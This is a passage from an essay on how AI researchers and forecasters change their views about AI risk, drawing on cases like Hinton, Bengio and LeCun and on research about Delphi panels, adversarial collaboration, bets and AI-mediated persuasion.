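Hinton and Bengio were both unusually well protected from other people's disapproval. Hinton had sold a company to Google ten years earlier and could afford to retire, and he left Google so that he could speak freely. Bengio had tenure, and his salary didn't depend on an AI company. Students would still want to work with him, and journals would still publish him. Messeri found a similar pattern among geologists, where senior people were the first to adopt a disreputable idea. But newspapers report a Turing Award winner's change of mind and not a graduate student's,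 so we can't conclude from these cases that senior researchers convert more often.

Bengio's secure position can't fully explain why he changed his mind, because he already had it when he was still ignoring the risk. The evidence changed between then and 2023. Tenure also couldn't protect him from his own dismay, which seems to have been the larger obstacle to changing his view.

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and his position is about as secure, but he hasn't changed his mind. Critics point out that he worked for Meta until late 2025, and he then started an AI company, so he has had a financial interest throughout. But Hinton also worked for an AI company while he was changing his mind. LeCun also has a technical reason to differ, since he has long argued that systems trained mainly on text can't reach human-level intelligence. He would therefore expect ChatGPT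 to impress people whether or not dangerous AI was close, so its success would be little evidence either way (a likelihood ratio near 1).

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all worked on neural networks when most of the field considered them a dead end, and AlexNet's success proved the three right. Each therefore has good reason to trust his own judgment over his colleagues'. This may help explain why Hinton and Bengio could break with the field over AI risk and why LeCun isn't troubled that they did.

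Some people changed their minds while moving toward a community. Holden Karnofsky, who later cofounded Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's research organization in 2012. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about three subjects, including the importance of risks from AI and the value of the effective altruism community. Good arguments from people he was getting to know may have persuaded him, or he may have found the arguments more persuasive because he liked the people. Readers can't tell which from his essay, and he may not know either.

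### People who became less worried

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in talks and interviews between 2018 and 2020 that the classic arguments for AI catastrophe had gaps and had received too little scrutiny. This was unwelcome to many effective altruists, but his career didn't suffer. He went on to direct the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group supported by donors from the same community. He had also said that AI risk deserved more work than it was getting, so his criticism didn't question the field's purpose.

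Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", because he thought he had found a way to build AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. He may be right, but the solution is his own, and his nonprofit LawZero exists to develop it. Other safety researchers have no reason to think less of him for his optimism, since he still says the danger is real and is working to reduce it.

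People who abandon the shared goal get a colder reception. In 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and had received funding from Open Philanthropy, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. One of them, Matthew Barnett, had written about AI risk on LessWrong and now argues for faster progress. Some people in AI safety complained publicly that Epoch's research had ended up helping to speed up AI. They objected more to the founders' actions than to any estimate of the risk. Still, others in the community who were becoming less worried could see how some of their friends might react if they acted on their changed views.

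### Is there time for a new generation?

In 2023, Bengio forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043. Retirement can't change the field's views much by then. In a field of constant size that loses 3% of its members a year, only about 26% will have left after a decade. With the entrants from the earlier example, the worried share would rise from 20% to 28%.

Growth is faster, but new researchers have little power at first. A student who starts a PhD in 2026 will probably finish in the early 2030s and might direct a laboratory or advise a minister some years later. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all 50 or younger, so none is likely to retire within the decade. If the important decisions come before the mid-2030s, most of the people making them will be people who work on AI now and have already formed a view.

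Eminent people who change their minds could speed up a shift in views by influencing what newcomers believe. Azoulay and colleagues found that a star scientist's presence can discourage outsiders from entering a field. If so, a star who publicly changes sides might encourage them to enter while still alive, though nobody has measured whether Hinton's warnings had this effect.

People who expect advanced AI soon have the most reason to persuade today's researchers and officials, because they can't wait for the next generation. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters' 2026 median forecast of 2047 has more time. By then, a student who starts a PhD in 2026 at 22 will be 43, about as old as Anthropic's chief executive is now.

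## Which forms of exchange make it cheaper to change one's mind?

People who want to persuade today's researchers and officials can offer them better evidence or make it easier for them to accept the evidence. Several formats for argument are meant to do the latter, but how much they can help depends on how harshly people judge someone who changes their mind.

### Admitting a mistake

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to replicate a finding. Some imagined the finding was their own, and others imagined it was someone else's. The original scientist then either wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong" or stood by the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, scientists expected damage of 2.87 to their own reputation, but those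 judging someone else put the damage at 2.24. They also judged scientists who admitted the mistake slightly less harshly (2.09) than those who didn't (2.38).

These were volunteers, mostly recruited through psychology networks, and they leaned toward supporting replication, so they may have been unusually forgiving. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites other research suggesting that scientists have good reason to fear a failed replication. The failure in the scenario was already public, whereas a researcher who privately doubts her view of AI risk can avoid the question by saying nothing.

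The public seems to forgive researchers who doubt their own findings, too. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, had German participants read invented interviews with a psychologist. In their second study, participants rated the credibility of his future research at 4.28 out of 6 if he expressed doubts about his old findings, and 4.24 if he didn't discuss them. If he called his findings definite, the rating fell to 3.63.

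Moral positions are harder to give up. Tamar Kreps and her colleagues ran 15 experiments with more than 5,500 Americans about leaders who changed their minds. *Mind Changing Can Be Risky* (Neuroscience News) reports that participants thought leaders were more hypocritical if they had first defended their position on moral rather than practical grounds, even when participants agreed with the new position. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) notes that the effect was modest and that some of the experiments didn't find it. Leaders who said a personal experience had changed them, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, seemed more courageous but no less hypocritical. *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* (Fritz, 2023) objects that the experiments left out details people normally use to tell a sincere change from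 pandering.

People on both sides of the AI debate make moral arguments, such as that building advanced AI is a crime against humanity or that slowing it down will lead to millions of deaths. Someone who has made such an argument will probably find it harder to back down than someone who has put the risk at "about 20%". This seems to be partly because the reversal is more surprising. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising Role of Surprise in Hypocrisy* describes an experiment about a man who spoke up for chocolate ice cream and then served vanilla at a party. Participants thought he was more of a hypocrite if he had been passionate about chocolate. People who say in advance what would change their minds, as the participants in the 2023 AI risk study did, may therefore be judged less harshly when they change them, because others are less surprised.

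### Do people overestimate the penalty?

Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, asked some Democrats and Republicans how a member of their own party would treat them if they moved away from the party's view. They asked others how they would treat a member who did this. These are average answers from three of the experiments, where 1 means no rejection and 7 means a great deal:

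| Change of view | Expected rejection | Actual rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Switching sides on abortion, immigration or guns | 3.95 | 2.59 |
| Agreeing slightly less with the party on one of these, after a friendly chat | 3.14 | 2.02 |
| Switching sides on AI surveillance or online gambling, described as splitting the parties | 4.42 | 2.74 |
| The same switch, described as not splitting the parties | 3.13 | 2.10 |

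In the second experiment, 79% of participants expected a worse reaction than their chat partner reported. About 19% expected the partner to choose someone else for a paid task, but only 8% of partners did. The last two rows show that calling an issue partisan increased actual rejection somewhat and expected rejection much more.

If AI researchers make the same mistake, some of them are staying silent for no good reason. The researcher in the earlier payoff example stood to gain $10,000 by following the evidence but thought it would cost her $50,000. If the true cost was $8,000, she would have been $2,000 better off speaking up.

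But Spelman and colleagues mostly studied strangers, who couldn't fire each other or turn down each other's grants. An AI safety researcher's fears may be more accurate because she knows her colleagues and has seen how they treat people. Nobody seems to have checked this, although it would be easy to ask the staff of a safety organization how their colleagues would treat them if they cut their risk estimate to 1%, and then ask the colleagues.

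### Anonymous rounds

The oldest of these formats is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately. An organizer sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Because the summary is anonymous, the other panelists can't see who changed their answer, and a junior panelist can more easily contradict a famous one.

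In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of people's independent answers in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two. The panels were more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five of eight comparisons and less accurate in one. These comparisons need questions with known answers, so they can't show whether Delphi would improve estimates for 2100.

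Private estimates also help because people defend a position more stubbornly once they have declared it. In a 1989 experiment, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger told people that they would have to justify their opinions to someone. Those who wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion considered more sides of the issue, while those who had already stated one mostly looked for ways to defend it. Probabilities let a forecaster change her mind in small steps, but publishing them beside her name makes each one a public position that she may then defend.

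### Agreeing on the test

Opponents in an adversarial collaboration choose the test before they know the result, so the loser can't easily call it unfair, and accepting the result looks less like surrender. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an early example in 2001, with Mellers as referee. Kahneman had shown that people who read about Linda, a politically active woman, often say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake came partly from the word "and" and would disappear if people were asked how many women out of 100 fit each description.

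Asking for numbers of women didn't remove the mistake on its own. The mistake disappeared with Hertwig's clearer wording, but only after the team also removed some unrelated items from the list. Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the results differently, so they had narrowed their dispute but not ended it. Similarly, the rival camps in the study of political rigidity later accepted the same numbers, and each could cite them as support for its own view.

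In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of participants said that beliefs had shifted. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher, saying that adversarial collaborations are rare, don't overcome bias and often end with a call for more research. One difficulty is finding a test that both sides care about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory can make a prediction may lead to one that is peripheral to all of them. The 2023 AI risk study had a similar problem, since few of its questions about 2030 mattered much to either side.

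Double crux is a conversational version of the same idea, developed by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley that teaches reasoning skills. Suppose a woman wants the government to license large AI training runs and a man doesn't. She would change her mind if company safety tests reliably caught dangerous behavior, and he would change his if they didn't. They can then look into safety tests together instead of arguing about licenses. Neither has to give up a position they care about at the start, and the smaller question is less politically charged.

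Double crux depends on finding a crux that both people share, and the 2023 participants mostly couldn't find one. It also assumes that people know why they hold their opinions. Someone protecting an identity might sincerely name a crux, lose the argument about it, and then discover another. No published controlled trial of the method seems to exist, so the case for it rests on the experience of people who like using it.

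### Making the other side's case

In some formats, people must state their opponents' view well enough that the opponents approve. Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test" is a stricter version, in which judges try to tell imitators from real believers. Participants can say things that would otherwise seem disloyal, because everyone knows they are playing a role. Arguing the other side may also persuade them of it, and students who argue against their own position in classroom debates tend to end up less polarized.

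Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker (2019) ran three experiments in which 2,734 participants came up with arguments against their own views. Those who imagined being someone on the other side changed their minds less than those who simply listed arguments. Their arguments tended to rest on values they didn't share, and so didn't persuade them. This effect was smaller when the imagined opponent had similar values.

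This suggests that it could be a mistake for a superforecaster to impersonate a worried LessWrong user. She might learn more by asking what would convince another superforecaster that AI is dangerous.

### Loyal dissenters

Self-affirmation showed early promise. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele found that people with strong views on the death penalty were less critical of opposing evidence after affirming something else they valued. But the studies that Benjamin Lyons and colleagues combined make self-affirmation hard to recommend.

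Spelman and colleagues tried a more specific reminder, asking people to think about their past loyalty to their party. This made them expect less rejection, which was closer to how others actually reacted. An AI safety researcher might similarly find it easier to voice a doubt after recalling ten years of work for the field. But the exercise targets her fear of speaking, and it may not lead her to question a belief she has never doubted.

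Hearing the evidence from a friend can also make listening to it less risky for one's reputation. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* describes experiments by Mohamed Hussein and Christian Wheeler in which people admired members of their party who listened to a contrary view from a fellow member, but disapproved of those who listened to the same view from a member of the other party. Stafford notes in *The costs of being open-minded* that following the wrong social media account could be enough to draw disapproval.

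The best field test is a month-long advertising campaign about climate change, which Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported on in 2021. The campaign showed Republicans in two congressional districts videos by people they might identify with. Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans rose by several percentage points. The change was small, but the campaign was short and the subject is highly polarized.

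People listen to a trusted messenger partly out of loyalty and partly because they judge the messenger's opinion to be evidence. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings may have carried weight with machine learning researchers because he was one of them, because he knew the technology, or both.

### Bets

A bet mostly adds a financial penalty for being wrong. It can also make backing down easier, because both sides have agreed in advance on what would count as losing. But the loser can pay without changing their mind. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over the next ten years. All five did after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576 but continued to warn about overpopulation.

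People who disagree about AI have found ways to bet despite the difficulty of collecting after a catastrophe. In 2017 Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

A more informative wager was about whether an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky expects AI to advance in more sudden jumps than Paul Christiano does. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of gold at less than 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. The gold-medal result in 2025 therefore favored Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of at least 2. An onlooker who had given each view of how AI advances a 50% chance of being right should have raised Yudkowsky's to about 67%. That is a reasonable update from one good forecast, but it is far too small to settle a dispute about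 extinction.

### Talking to a machine

A person who concedes a point to a chatbot has no audience. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. They then gave these reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person otherwise. After three rounds of conversation, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was still down two months later. Belief hardly changed among people who discussed an unrelated topic.

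This result is striking because many psychologists had thought that evidence couldn't change such beliefs. The effect seems to come more from the arguments than from the privacy. In later experiments by the same team, it largely disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without using facts. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the effect didn't depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. If it came from the lack of a human listener, those who believed they were talking to a person should have changed their minds less. However, they thought that person was a stranger, and people risk little by conceding to a stranger online. Nobody has compared a private chat with one that the participant's friends can read.

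Trust in a chatbot may also depend on one's group, which is an awkward problem when the topic is AI risk. A safety researcher could suspect that a company had trained its chatbot to be reassuring, while a skeptic might suspect that Anthropic's had learned its makers' fears. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes work in which telling people that the arguments came from ChatGPT made them neither more nor less persuasive, although people changed their minds more when they believed the arguments came from a human expert. Those participants had no special reason to distrust ChatGPT on the topic, whereas people arguing about whether AI is dangerous might.

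Watching two chatbots debate could make it easier for people to change their minds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, two AI systems argued opposite sides of claims about Covid and climate change for people with strong prior beliefs. The debates led to more accurate judgments than advice from a single AI, but they helped people with mainstream views more than skeptics.

### Machines as mediators

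AI can also mediate between people. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" asks each member of a small group for an opinion and drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. The members rank the drafts and criticize the winner, and the system revises it. The members never have to confront each other. DeepMind tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain, and their views tended to be closer together afterward. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred its statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. Compared with the human statements, the AI's presented the majority's position better and included the minority's about equally well.

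A statement that everyone can accept isn't necessarily more accurate. A group could probably agree that "AI poses serious risks that deserve attention" without anyone changing their estimate of the risk.

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a scientific dispute over whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture, and whether they do so even more when those minorities live in their own community. Language models extracted each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. The experiments found both effects, and afterward the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues think an AI can make the process feel fairer by acting as an impartial observer, but they didn't compare their project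 with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. They also had an experiment that could answer the question, so the convergence may be due mostly to the data.

Other systems protect dissenters directly. *Who Does What?* describes one in which a member of the minority privately gives an opinion to an AI, which then presents it to the group as its own. A student whose labmates laugh at AI risk could use this system to find out how they would respond. In another experiment, an AI assigned to be devil's advocate had only a limited effect, perhaps because people can easily dismiss an objection that nobody holds.

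### What people have tried on AI risk

The 2022 tournament resembled a Delphi exercise in some ways, since participants forecast alone before they saw other people's estimates and revised them. The 2023 study used more of these formats:

| Feature | What it should make easier | Did the 2023 study have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | Backing down without embarrassment | Partly, since the report used aliases but opponents met on video |
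| Tests agreed in advance | Accepting an unwelcome result | Partly, since nearly all of the results would come years later |
| Search for cruxes | Conceding one point at a time | Yes |
| Summarizing the other side | Taking its arguments seriously | Yes |
| Probabilities in place of positions | Moving without changing sides | Yes, but the organizers sorted people into two sides |
| Messengers from one's own group | Listening without seeming disloyal | Mostly no |
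| Self-affirmation or a loyalty reminder | Feeling secure enough to disagree | No |
| Bets | Agreeing on what counts as losing | No |
| AI as go-between | Conceding without an audience | No |

The study was therefore well designed to help people understand each other, but it did little to protect them from pressure from their own side. It provides little evidence about what would happen if superforecasters heard the case for danger from another superforecaster, or if concerned participants could submit a fully anonymous final estimate.

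Opponents have also written joint statements. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. The same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. That November, in the magazine *Asterisk*, members of both teams published a list of points they agreed on.

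They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that aligning it with human intentions is an unsolved problem, and that it shouldn't control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if sufficiently general and capable AI arrived soon. Their main disagreement, over whether such AI will arrive soon, did not change.

A joint statement lets both sides concede points at the same time, which looks better than conceding alone. It may help readers even more, because someone who admires Narayanan and Kapoor can now say that alignment is unsolved without sounding like a "doomer", and an admirer of *AI 2027* can accept that AI may keep failing at mundane tasks. But nobody seems to have measured whether the statement changed readers' views, and both teams could sign it without changing their own views.

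### Making it too easy

Making it easier to change one's mind also makes it easier to follow the crowd. Suppose five members of a Delphi panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The organizer tells them the median is 10%, and each moves halfway toward it. Their estimates are now 5.5%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 35%. The range has halved and the panel looks closer to consensus, although the only new information its members received was the group's median.

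In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers. When the students could see each other's estimates, the estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, because people can follow a crowd without knowing who is in it. Mediated discussion has the same weakness. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Consensus or Diversity?* that members of a minority may adjust their views toward what they take to be the group's norm.

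People seem to revise their views better when they are given reasons along with the numbers. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that panelists who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than those who received only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. A panel on AI risk should therefore be judged by whether its members can say which argument changed their minds, and a small change may be a better sign than a large one.

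Panelists can also write down their own answer before they see anyone else's. In Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's 1955 experiment on judging the lengths of lines, people who did this were much less likely to go along with the group's wrong answers. But the same commitment would have made it harder for them to abandon a wrong answer of their own.
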